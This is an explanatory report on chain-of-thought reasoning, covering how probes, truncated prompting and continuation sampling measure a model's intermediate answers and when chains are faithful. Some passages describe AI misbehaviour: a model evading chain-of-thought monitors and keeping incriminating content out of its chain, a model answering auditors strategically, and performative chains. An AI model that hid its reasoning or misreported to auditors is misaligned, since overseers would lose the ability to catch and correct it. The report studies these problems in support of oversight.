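# Intermediate and final answers in chain-of-thought reasoning, and what they mean for training probes

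## What are an intermediate answer, a final answer and a probe?

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Some researchers try to track which answer the model favours as it writes by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

Suppose a model gets this multiple-choice question. Six tickets cost 40 euros each, the tickets are 10 percent off, and there is a single booking fee of 5 euros. What does the order cost? The options are A) 240, B) 245, C) 216 and D) 221. The model writes:

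> Six tickets at 40 euros come to 240 euros. The booking fee brings that to 245, so B looks right. Wait, the tickets are 10 percent off, which makes them 216. The answer is C.

Training a probe on this chain requires labeling each word with a letter. The last sentence should be labeled C, because the model is writing C there. The words before "Wait" could be labeled C, the answer the model ended with, or B, the answer it was clearly heading for at "so B looks right".

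The ticket chain is made up, but real chains also change answers partway through. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) follows DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, through a question about what a print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe favoured B at the start, which fits the older Python 2 syntax, and its confidence in B rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model began considering the difference between the two versions. The text and the probe's output then both changed to C, according to the research company Goodfire's own summary of the paper, also titled *Reasoning Theater*.

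### Chains, tokens and hidden states

A chain of thought splits a problem into pieces that the model can handle one at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model squares the legs and adds the results to get 169, takes the square root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

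Some models write like this when the prompt asks for it, while reasoning models do it because of their training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's reasoning models learn, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to produce a long chain before they respond, to try different strategies and to recognise their mistakes. So training encourages a model to write "Wait" in the middle of a chain.

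The model writes its chain of thought one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To pick the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) uses two fairly small models. A hidden state has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

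In models of this kind, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden states over "so B looks right" therefore contain no information from the next sentence, about the discount. But the question also mentions the discount, so these states may already contain a trace of the coming correction. Whether they do is an empirical question that reading the chain can't settle.

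### Three answers that can all differ

We number the tokens of a chain from 1 to $T$ and fix one layer of the model. The following notation is enough for the probing experiments.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the ticket chain |
|---|---|---|
| $h_i$ | hidden state at position $i$ | a vector for each token |
| $a_i$ | intermediate answer at position $i$ | B, just before "Wait" |
| $a_T$ | final answer, the one the model gives when its chain ends naturally | C |
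| $a^*$ | correct answer, the one in the dataset's key | D |

The correct answer is D, because the discounted tickets cost 216 euros and the booking fee brings the total to 221. The model corrected its earlier error by applying the discount, but it dropped the fee and ended with another wrong answer. So $a_i$, $a_T$ and $a^*$ are three different letters.

Papers differ in which two of these they compare. Han and colleagues keep only the chains that end correctly, so $a_T$ and $a^*$ are always the same in their analysis. Boppana and colleagues score their probes against $a_T$ for most of the paper, but switch to $a^*$ when they measure how much accuracy a model loses by stopping early. A probe's "88 percent accuracy" could therefore describe how well it predicts the model's final answer or how well it predicts the correct answer, and the two often differ on hard questions.

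A researcher can read the final answer $a_T$ at the end of the chain and look up the correct answer $a^*$ in the key, but has to use some procedure to obtain the intermediate answer $a_i$. One such procedure is truncated prompting, which cuts the chain at position $i$ and prompts the model to answer at once. A different procedure may return a different letter. At some positions, there may be no answer to obtain. For example, it would be odd to say the model has one after "Six tickets at".

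### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that classify images. For language models the recipe is the same. A researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the hidden states at one layer, and pairs each with a label $y$, here one of four letters. The probe turns a hidden state into four probabilities:

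$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each answer. Multiplying a row by $h_i$ gives that answer a score, and $b$ adds a constant to it. The softmax exponentiates the four scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives four positive numbers that add up to 1.

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the probe gives to the labelled answer. If the label is C and the probe puts 0.7 on C, the loss is about 0.36. If it puts 0.05 on C, the loss is about 3.0, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The label is used only in this loss, and nothing else in training specifies what the probe should detect.

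The model stays fixed while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take measurements at many places without influencing what they measure. The probe is also much smaller than the model. With four possible answers and hidden states the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, a linear probe has 16,388 parameters to learn, compared with the model's eight billion, and it can only compute weighted sums. If such a simple probe succeeds, the hidden state probably already contained the information in a simple form, so the probe did not have to work out the answer itself.

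A probe can still memorise its training data, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on held-out questions. All the tokens from a question must therefore go into either the training set or the test set. If the tokens of the ticket chain were divided between the two, the probe could do well by recognising the tickets. Han and colleagues divide their data into five parts by item, and Boppana and colleagues test on 528 held-out questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

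Researchers then need to compare that accuracy with chance, which is 25 percent for four equally common answers but varies with the task. If a model chooses C in 40 percent of its chains, a probe that always outputs C scores 40 percent without using any information about a particular chain. Han and colleagues used puzzles with varying numbers of candidates, and guessing the final answer would have succeeded 18.6 percent of the time in their main set for Qwen3.5-4B. A useful check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. When Boppana and colleagues did this, the probe reached 28.24 percent, and a real result has to be well above that.

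A probe that does clear it shows that information about the label is present at that layer and position. It does not show that the model uses the information or, as Han and colleagues stress, that the model has settled on an answer.

### How an attention probe differs

A linear probe of this sort sees a single hidden state. An attention probe sees all of them up to position $i$ and learns which ones to look at. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give the form that later work on chains has taken over. Written out for several answers, the weight on position $j$ and the score of answer $k$ are

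$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q \cdot h_m)}, \qquad s_k = \sum_{j \le i} w_j \,(v_k \cdot h_j)$$

and a softmax over the scores gives the probabilities. Training sets the vector $q$, which decides how much each token matters, and the vectors $v_k$, which decide what a token contributes to each answer. In the ticket chain such a probe might put most of its weight on "245" and "B" while those are the latest results, and move it to "216" later. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, set this design beside cruder ways of reducing many hidden states to one, such as taking their mean or keeping only the last.

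Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probes on random prefixes of chains, with the final answer as the label, so that the probes would work at any length. They then ran the probes at every position and averaged the accuracy, first over the positions in each question and then over questions. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the best attention probe agreed with the final answer 87.98 percent of the time, compared with 31.85 percent for the best linear probe. Their explanation is that the model updates its current answer at particular tokens rather than keeping it in every token's hidden state, so a probe that reads only one token will usually miss it.

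That explanation is plausible, but the gap may be overstated. The linear probe was trained with the same settings as the best attention probe, and it might have done better with its own tuning. These settings matter a lot, since the attention probe fell to about 25.5 percent when its learning rate was a hundred times smaller.

An attention probe's output at position $i$ summarises the whole chain so far, including any letter the model wrote earlier, so it does not measure $h_i$ alone. Neither kind of probe can output "no answer yet". The softmax probabilities for the four letters always sum to 1, so the closest a probe can get is an even spread. When Boppana and colleagues had a second language model infer the coming answer from the text of the unfinished chains, they allowed it to reply "N/A".

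### Faithful chains and faithful signals

Researchers use the word "faithful" both for chains and for measurements, and the two uses come apart.

A chain is faithful when its text matches the computation that led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this in terms of a path. Information should travel from the prompt through the chain to the answer, with no direct shortcut. One can test for a shortcut by altering the chain. If the answer stays the same whatever the chain contains, the model was probably answering from the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe another way a chain can be unfaithful, the silent correction, in which the model fixes a mistake without mentioning the fix in the text. For example, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides.

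A signal, such as a probe's output or the answer a model gives when someone cuts its chain short, is faithful at a given position in the chain if it matches what the model would answer at that point. Each position therefore needs its own check. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that tests of chains generally evaluate a model or a full response rather than individual steps.

In the ticket example, the chain and the signal can both be faithful even though the answer changes. The model reaches 245, leans towards B and writes "so B looks right". It then accounts for the discount, writes "Wait" and changes its answer to C. If the words track the computation, the whole chain is faithful, including the part about B. A signal that gives B before "Wait" and C at the end is faithful too. A signal that already gave C at "so B looks right" would correctly predict the final answer but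 misreport the model's answer at that point.

Barez and colleagues also require a faithful chain to reason soundly, so C's error, the lost booking fee, would count against it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, leaves accuracy out of the definition of faithfulness. That is the better choice for work on probes, because a probe can correctly detect that a model is about to make a mistake.

In the opposite case, which Boppana and colleagues call performative, the chain lags behind the model. On a question about the term "New World Order", their probe gave option B a probability of over 90 percent before DeepSeek-R1 began its written reasoning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times. If the probe's output is a faithful signal, the chain is not faithful there. But the probe's output may not be faithful, because the probe had learned to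 predict the chain's final answer.

### Why look inside the model at all

A chain of thought can leave out what drove the answer. Young put hints into 498 multiple-choice questions and counted how often the chain acknowledged the hint when it had changed the model's answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across 12 open-weight models. Earlier work had found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but omissions were common under all three.

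The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that Astra's monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading the chain, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so the finding does not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI still concludes that developers need auditing techniques beyond examining the chain.

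Tyagi and Heimersheim argue for using probes because a model might conceal its objectives in what it writes. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether models form internal representations coherent enough for a probe to find.

A probe needs a label for every hidden state it trains on. Researchers usually use the final answer $a_T$ at every position, because they can read it off the end of the chain. If the model changed its answer along the way, as it did after "so B looks right", the label at positions before the change is an answer the model did not yet favour.

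## How does truncated prompting obtain an intermediate answer, and what does it measure?

A researcher could use truncated prompting on the ticket chain by keeping everything up to "so B looks right", adding "The answer is" and seeing which letter the model favours next. That letter is the forced answer at that point. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues called this method early answering and used it to test whether chains are faithful.

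### From a saved chain to a forced answer

The procedure has six steps.

1. Let the model answer the question as usual, and save the full chain.
2. Split the chain into steps $s_1, s_2, \dots$ at the ends of sentences, lines or paragraphs.
3. Keep the question $x$ and the first $i$ steps, and delete the rest. This gives the prefix $c_i = [x, s_1, \dots, s_i]$, where $i$ now counts steps instead of tokens.
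4. Append a suffix that calls for an answer, such as "The answer is".
5. Run the model once on this text and read the logits of the candidate answers. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token.
6. Repeat for every $i$.

If $z_a$ is the logit of candidate $a$, the probability of that candidate at step $i$ is

$$q_i(a) = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_{b} \exp(z_b)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The forced answer is the candidate with the highest $q_i$. This is the same softmax that a probe uses, but the scores come from the model's own output, so the researcher doesn't have to train anything.

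In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this formula to estimate whether a model's final answer is correct. They prompted two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to write each small reasoning step on its own line. They then split the chains at the line breaks and appended "Final Answer:" to each prefix.

Reasoning models need a longer suffix because they have to leave their thinking mode before they can answer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) studied three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models. For the Qwen3 models, they added a sentence about the user's limited time, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. They cut each chain at every tenth of its length in tokens, so a cut could fall mid-sentence.

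The two groups normalise their probabilities differently. Yu and colleagues divide by the candidates' total probability, so the $q_i$ always sum to 1, even when the model was about to write something else. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 0.02, gives B, C and D 0.01 each, and spreads the other 0.95 over words that aren't answers, the formula gives A 40 percent. Ballon and colleagues keep the probabilities over the whole vocabulary and report the share that falls outside the answer letters. When that share is high, the letters' probabilities are weak evidence of what the model would have written.

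### When the answers aren't letters

Reading one logit per candidate works only if the candidates start with different tokens, as letters do. If the candidates are 110, 120 and 210 and the model writes numbers digit by digit, the first two both start with "1", so their first-token logits can't separate them.

One solution is to score each candidate in full. Yu and colleagues describe how an earlier method, CoVo, does this. For a candidate $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, it computes

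$$d(c_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_j \mid c_i, y_{<j})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the candidate after the ones before it. A lower $d$ means that the answer is more probable, and dividing by $|y|$ keeps long answers from losing just because they are long. An open-ended question has no list of candidates, so CoVo collects them from the endings of other chains for the same question.

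The simpler solution is to let the model write a short answer after the suffix and then parse it, for example by extracting the first number. This sometimes fails because the model resumes its calculation or writes something without a number. Yu and colleagues excluded outputs that had no readable answer at the ends of their chains, which made up at most 0.85 percent of the total. Early cuts would probably produce more failures, since the model has less reasoning to work from. Dropping these cases would make the model look more settled on an answer early in the chain than it was. It is better to count "no answer" as a separate outcome and report how often it occurs.

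### Letting the model finish instead

Continuation sampling starts from the same prefix $c_i$ but adds no suffix. The model writes the rest of the chain many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the researcher counts where the completions end:

$$r_i(a) = \frac{\text{number of completions from } c_i \text{ that end in } a}{\text{number of completions from } c_i}$$

*Thought Branches* (2025) argues for studying such distributions of resampled chains, because any single chain is only one of many the model could have written.

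The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a model is asked to "Add 10 to 50, multiply the result by 100, divide the result by 50", with the options A) 110, B) 120 and C) 210. The model writes one line for each operation, reaching 60, then 6000, then 120. This table illustrates the difference with invented numbers, assuming 20 completions per cut.

| Cut | $q_i$ for A, B, C | $r_i$ for A, B, C |
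|---|---|---|
| before any reasoning | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| after 60 | 0.41, 0.31, 0.28 | 0.00, 0.95, 0.05 |
| after 6000 | 0.44, 0.29, 0.27 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| after 120 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |

The third row comes from logits of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.9. Their exponentials are about 4.06, 2.72 and 2.46, which sum to 9.23, and 4.06 divided by 9.23 is 0.44. The forced answer after 6000 is A, or 110, which is wrong, and its probability is not much higher than chance. The model has no answer yet because it hasn't done the division. But it does the division correctly whenever it can write another line, so all 20 completions end at 120.

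So $q_i$ estimates what the model can answer now, and $r_i$ estimates what it would answer if it kept reasoning. A more capable model might divide 6000 by 50 without writing out the step, and then $q_i$ would favour B one line earlier. The two estimates can differ without either being wrong. In the ticket chain, a cut after "so B looks right" would probably give B as the forced answer, while most completions might account for the discount and end at C. The chain's own final answer comes from one completion from that point.

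Ballon and colleagues took the questions on which one model's forced answer was wrong and gave the unfinished chain to a second, usually stronger model, which either had to answer at once or could reason further first. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With the first fifth of the chain, the second model was correct in 20.8 to 34.1 percent of cases when it answered at once and 42.9 to 68.1 percent when it could continue, depending on the pair of models. With four-fifths of the chain, the ranges were 16.4 to 24.6 percent and 25.5 to 50.3 percent. The same text can therefore lead to different answers depending on whether the model can reason further before answering. This isn't quite a comparison of $q_i$ and $r_i$ for one model, because the second model was reading another model's chain.

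Continuation sampling also has weaknesses. Even if all twenty sampled completions end in the same answer, the true rate of ending in a different one could still be about one in seven. And on an easy question, $r_i$ can be close to 1 before the model has written anything, so it doesn't show when the model worked out the answer.

### Does the suffix create the answer?

A model halfway through a calculation doesn't normally write "The answer is". Adding that suffix therefore creates a context that never occurred in the original chain, and the model might reach the forced answer only because of the suffix.

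The suffix can't change the hidden states before it, so if the researcher keeps the original prompt word for word, the model recomputes the same hidden states for $c_i$ that it had when it wrote the chain. But the answer comes from new hidden states over the suffix, which the model did not compute in the original run. The model may have had the information needed for an answer without having combined it.

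To check whether the suffix's wording matters, Ballon and colleagues repeated their analysis of the Qwen3 models with a suffix that only closed the thinking mode and left out the sentence about limited time. They found the same patterns, so that sentence did not cause them. The patterns could still result from interrupting the model, which both suffixes do.

They also tested whether an unusual context alone could change the answers. When they replaced the chain with random tokens of the same length, accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of its level with no chain. The full, real chains raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points. A chain from a different question did more harm than random tokens, changing accuracy by between −18.4 and +3.0 points. So the forced answers depend mainly on the content of the chain, and irrelevant content can mislead the model.

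Sensible precautions are to try several suffixes, cut at the ends of sentences, and check how much probability falls on tokens that aren't answers. Even with these precautions, a forced answer doesn't record what the model was already computing and can only show what it would have answered if stopped at that point.

### What could any reader work out from the text?

A forced answer may also reveal nothing about the model that wrote the chain. If the chain already contains "6000 ÷ 50 = 120", anyone can pick option B. The same might be true when the text contains enough evidence for an answer without stating one.

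Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, studied how much a model gets from the text alone. One model (the writer) wrote a complete chain, and then the same model or a different one (the reader) received that fixed text and gave an answer. Wang and Wei call the reader the "probe model", but it is a full language model, not one of the small classifiers discussed in this report. They used eight writer-reader pairings from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 1,500 examples per condition on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks.

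To test whether the reader just copies a sentence such as "therefore the answer is C", Wang and Wei deleted every sentence that declared an answer, which removed roughly 3 to 11 percent of the words. In the pairing they used for this test, the full chain raises accuracy on the benchmark MMLU-Pro from 58.3 to 84.3 percent. Deleting these sentences made no statistically detectable difference on MMLU-Pro or on the medical questions of MedQA, and it lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning.

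They then cut off the ends of the chains, which is very close to truncated prompting. Accuracy fell smoothly, in nearly a straight line, as they removed more text, so the evidence for the answer was spread along the whole chain. If a concluding passage had held most of the useful evidence, accuracy would have dropped sharply once that passage was gone and then leveled off.

The reader didn't need a coherent argument to benefit from the chain either. In one pairing on MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 49.9 percent without the chain and 84.2 percent with it. When Wang and Wei shuffled the sentences, accuracy was still 83.5 percent. It fell to 78.3 percent when they shuffled blocks of three words and to 69.6 percent when they shuffled all the words, which still kept more than half of the gain. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no gain, so the benefit came from words specific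 to the solution.

Ballon and colleagues ran a similar test and found that shuffling removed more of the accuracy gain. Their shuffled chains raised accuracy by 0.3 to 10.8 points, compared with 18.1 to 33.1 points for the original chains. The results may differ because Ballon and colleagues shuffled tokens, which are often fragments of words, while Wang and Wei kept each word whole. Reasoning models' chains also tend to include answers that the model later rejects, and the reader can't tell which ones those were when the chain is shuffled.

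Both results partly support the objection. A forced answer can be a new inference from the written text, so a high $q_i$ for B doesn't show that the model had chosen B when it wrote that text. However, Wang and Wei measured whether readers answered correctly, not whether a reader's answer matched what the writer would have said at the same point.

Ballon and colleagues address that question more directly in an experiment with two models. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model had to answer immediately from four-fifths of the first model's chain, it repeated the first model's wrong answer in 50.2 to 66.1 percent of cases. Another model can therefore recover much of what a forced answer shows at that stage. However, some of the agreement would occur without any chain, because language models often choose the same wrong options.

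The remedy is to give the unfinished chain to an outside reader at every cut, as Boppana and colleagues did with their second language model. If the reader reaches the same answer at the same point, the forced answer adds no information beyond the text. If the forced answer appears earlier, the model is probably using something that the text doesn't spell out. The reader should also try the question without the chain, because a strong reader may solve the problem on its own.

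The objection matters if the forced answer is meant to reveal hidden reasoning, because the answer then has to go beyond the text. But an answer that the model infers from its own words is still its answer, so the objection doesn't matter to someone who wants to know only what the model would answer at a given point.

### Models that favour certain letters

When a model has little information about the answer, a bias toward certain letters can determine which option it picks. In the arithmetic table, the forced answer was A at the first three cuts. The model may have guessed 110 each time, or it may have been biased toward the letter A.

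Ballon and colleagues found that in 27 percent of its chains, Qwen3-8B used a LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer. At the end of these chains, the model put more probability on tokens that weren't answer letters, and it favoured A more among the letters. Its measured accuracy therefore fell between the 90 percent cut and the end of the chain, while the other four models improved. Someone who looked only at the forced answers might have concluded that the last tenth of the reasoning led the model to abandon correct answers.

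Answer letters can also distort the measurement without any bias. The first question in Ballon and colleagues' copy of GPQA Diamond asks which of four exoplanets, listed as a to d, has the highest density. The answer options are "A. d, B. a, C. b, D. c". In its chain, gpt-oss-20b first picks planet c and only later matches it to option D. Truncating the chain between those two points might well return C, even though the model had already picked the right planet.

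To deal with this bias, a researcher has to randomize the order of the options before the model starts writing. Reordering them afterwards doesn't work, because the chain already refers to them by letter. Randomizing spreads any bias evenly over right and wrong answers, but the bias can still make individual forced answers wrong. Comparing $q_i$ with the probabilities before any reasoning also helps. In the arithmetic example, A started at 0.38, so the chain contributed little to its 0.44 after 6000. This correction fails if the bias changes along the chain, as it did for Qwen3-8B. A bias that depends on where the chain is cut is especially harmful when training a probe on forced answers, because the probe can learn the position of the cut instead of the answer.

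### Could a model answer strategically?

In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which parts of a chain of thought influence the answer to a logical problem and which only sound plausible. A later post, *Exploring Belief States in LLM Chains of Thought*, reports that they cut the chain short and prompted the model for its confidence in the final answer. The post objects that a model might recognise that it is being audited and report a plausible confidence regardless of its internal state.

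This seems unlikely for ordinary exam questions, since the model has little reason to misreport which organelle produces a cell's energy. The objection is stronger when the question is about the model's own intentions, or when the model could gain something from its answer. The model has no space to write out a plan when we read only a single token's logits, but it wouldn't need a plan if it had learned during training to answer auditors in a certain way.

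*Exploring Belief States* suggests probes as a more passive measurement, because they don't require prompting the model for an answer, and proposes comparing a probe's output with the answers obtained by truncating the reasoning early. Agreement between the two would be reassuring only if the probe's labels came from a source other than forced answers, because a probe trained on forced answers will learn to reproduce any strategic ones among them.

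Continuation sampling is another useful check because it adds no question that could reveal the audit to the model. To deceive this check, a model would have to mislead in its normal work too. A gap between $q_i$ and $r_i$ is not by itself a sign of deception, as the arithmetic example shows. A forced answer late in the chain would be more suspicious if it contradicted both the written reasoning and nearly all of the continuations.

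### What the two methods cost

A forced answer to a multiple-choice question takes one pass through the model and at most one new token. If the software stores its computations for the prefix, the model only has to process the few tokens in the suffix. Yu and colleagues' chains typically had fewer than ten steps and so took fewer than ten passes to score. On a single graphics processor, their experiments took between 20 minutes and about four hours per dataset of 900 to 2,000 questions, including the time to write the chains and run all the methods they compared.

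Continuation sampling takes far more compute than forcing an answer because the model has to write out the rest of its reasoning each time. Suppose a reasoning model's chain is 10,000 tokens long, and a researcher cuts it at nine evenly spaced points and samples 20 completions from each. If the completions are about as long as the text they replace, the model writes 900,000 tokens for a single question, compared with nine tokens for nine forced answers.

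This difference affects which experiments are practical. With five models, three runs and eleven cuts per chain, Ballon and colleagues collected nearly two million forced answers on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. When they let a second model continue the chain, they used only four cuts and one run on that benchmark. A design that forced an answer at every cut, but sampled continuations only where the forced answer changes or the candidates are nearly tied, would use less compute. In the arithmetic example, this design would sample continuations after 6000, where the forced answer is little better than a guess.

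## How do intermediate answers differ from the final answer?

Forcing the model to answer after every sentence of a chain gives a sequence of letters, such as B, B, C, C. That sequence can relate to the final answer and to the text in five ways, which differ in whether the chain can be unfaithful and whether the final answer is the wrong label for earlier points in the chain.

### Five kinds of chain

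Early in a chain, the model may not have an answer. In the arithmetic example, the forced answer after 6000 was A, but this was little more than a guess. The chain is faithful, since it describes a calculation that is still under way. The accurate label at this point is "no answer yet", and labelling it A or B, the final answer, would be wrong.

A model can also revise a wrong answer. Suppose it is asked for the capital of Australia and writes, "Sydney is the largest city, so Sydney. But the parliament is in Canberra." It then answers Canberra, which is the wrong label for the first sentence because the answer there is Sydney. The chain is faithful if the model's answer changed at the same point as the text, and unfaithful if the model had already reached Canberra while it was still writing in favour of Sydney.

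Sometimes the model abandons a right answer. Asked how many months have 28 days, it writes, "They all have at least 28, so 12," then decides that the question must mean exactly 28 and answers 1. The chain can still be faithful when this happens, but the final-answer label is wrong for the first sentence, where the model still had the right answer.

In other chains, the model holds one answer throughout, although the text reads as if the model were still deliberating. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do this on the "New World Order" question. The final-answer label is then correct at every position. But a constant answer doesn't show whether the chain was performative, and so unfaithful, or whether the model was checking its answer and might have changed it if a check had failed.

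Finally, the answer line can contradict the conclusion reached in the text before it. A chain for the ticket question might reach the right total of 221 euros, which is option D, but end with "Answer: C". If the forced answer was C all along, the chain is unfaithful and the final-answer label is right. If the forced answer was D until the last line, the reasoning was faithful and the model matched its total to the wrong letter, so the label C is wrong for almost the whole chain.

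### The first measurements

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned as an assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of four sentences on average, and forced the model to answer before the first sentence and after each one. They then counted how often the forced answer matched the answer the model gave with the complete chain.

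Their score is the area over the curve. If $p(x)$ is the share of forced answers that match when the model sees a fraction $x$ of the chain, the score for chains of one length is

$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

and the score for a task is an average over lengths, weighted by how common each length is. A score of 0 means that the model gave its final answer from the start.

The scores ranged from 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, to 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. LogiQA scored 0.26, and the other five tasks scored between 0.05 and 0.12. The chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 percent of the time on the three lowest-scoring tasks.

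These scores don't separate the five cases. Without a chain, the model got 28 percent of the AQuA questions right, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options, so many of its early answers were probably guesses. On ARC Easy, it got 96 percent right without a chain and had few wrong answers to correct. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so the model must have abandoned right answers almost as often as it corrected wrong ones.

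### How often does the answer change?

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured this rate directly for newer models. They made each model answer before the chain and after each sentence of it, and recorded whether the answer ever changed. The table gives the percentage of chains with at least one change, with the percentage after smoothing in brackets. Smoothing counts a new answer only if it lasts for several sentences in a row.

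| Model | Multiple choice | Numeric answer | Search query | Tool selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.4 (33.0) | 80.6 (76.5) | 46.5 (37.0) | 2.3 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 (40.8) | 79.2 (75.2) | 39.9 (25.5) | 2.6 (1.4) |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.6 (34.7) | 81.8 (72.7) | 31.5 (20.2) | 3.6 (2.0) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.1 (26.9) | 68.8 (62.5) | 39.9 (19.8) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 43.9 (36.4) | 90.1 (85.4) | 25.3 (2.7) | 12.7 (3.9) |
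| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 49.7 (39.2) | 92.0 (86.7) | 11.6 (0.4) | 7.0 (2.9) |

How often the answer changes depends far more on the task than on the model. Qwen3-4B's answer changes in about 2 to 81 percent of queries, depending on the task. The 32 percent that Datta and colleagues report in their abstract is an average across these tasks.

Many of the changes are brief. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed 7.15 times per chain on the numeric problems, and smoothing reduced this to 1.64. Smoothing can also remove real changes, especially in short chains such as those for search queries, because a new answer near the end may not last long enough to be kept. The numeric rates could also be inaccurate because Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable first token of each answer. This method could miss a change between numbers that start with the same token, and it would count a change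 if the model began writing the same answer differently.

The table doesn't show whether the model had settled on the earlier answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked instead at answers that models wrote down. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and used another language model to find every candidate answer in the text. The next candidate repeated the previous one more than 90 percent of the time. Changes from a wrong candidate to a right one mostly happened less than 2 percent of the time. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

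The difference from the 80 percent rate on numeric problems is probably due to when each study started counting. Kang and colleagues started only once the model had written an answer, while Datta and colleagues forced answers from the beginning. Most changes on maths problems probably happen before the model has worked anything out. When a final-answer label is wrong on these problems, it is usually because the model has no answer yet, and only occasionally because it has a different one.

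A candidate answer written in the chain of thought isn't necessarily the one the model currently favours. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that on simpler puzzles, reasoning models often find the right solution early and then explore wrong ones. A model may still favour the right solution while writing out a wrong one.

### How often do models abandon a right answer?

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) directly estimated how often a chain reaches a correct answer early but ends with a wrong one. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B eight times on each of 367 harder competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Of the 2,936 chains, 100 (3.4 percent) gave a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens and still ended wrong. The rate was 3.8 percent on the harder OlympiadBench and 1.9 percent for Qwen3.5-2B.

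The losses were concentrated, with ten problems producing 40 percent of these chains. The count also depends on how often researchers force an answer. On 240 chains, Zhou and colleagues found five cases when they forced an answer every 512 tokens and seven when they forced one every 256 tokens.

The accuracy of forced answers among chains still running can fall as reasoning gets longer, even while those chains' answers improve, because easier problems finish sooner and drop out. Earlier work often took this fall as evidence that long reasoning damages answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same chains over each interval, answers improved by 20.0 points in total, but the loss of easier problems lowered accuracy by 24.4 points.

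They also tried to make the 1.5-billion-parameter model abandon correct answers. At 90 points where its forced answer was right, they inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier error and named a wrong answer. Immediately afterwards, only 32.2 percent of the forced answers were right. But when the model could continue, it ended with the right answer 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the inserted sentence. So a forced answer can change even when the chain will still reach the same final answer.

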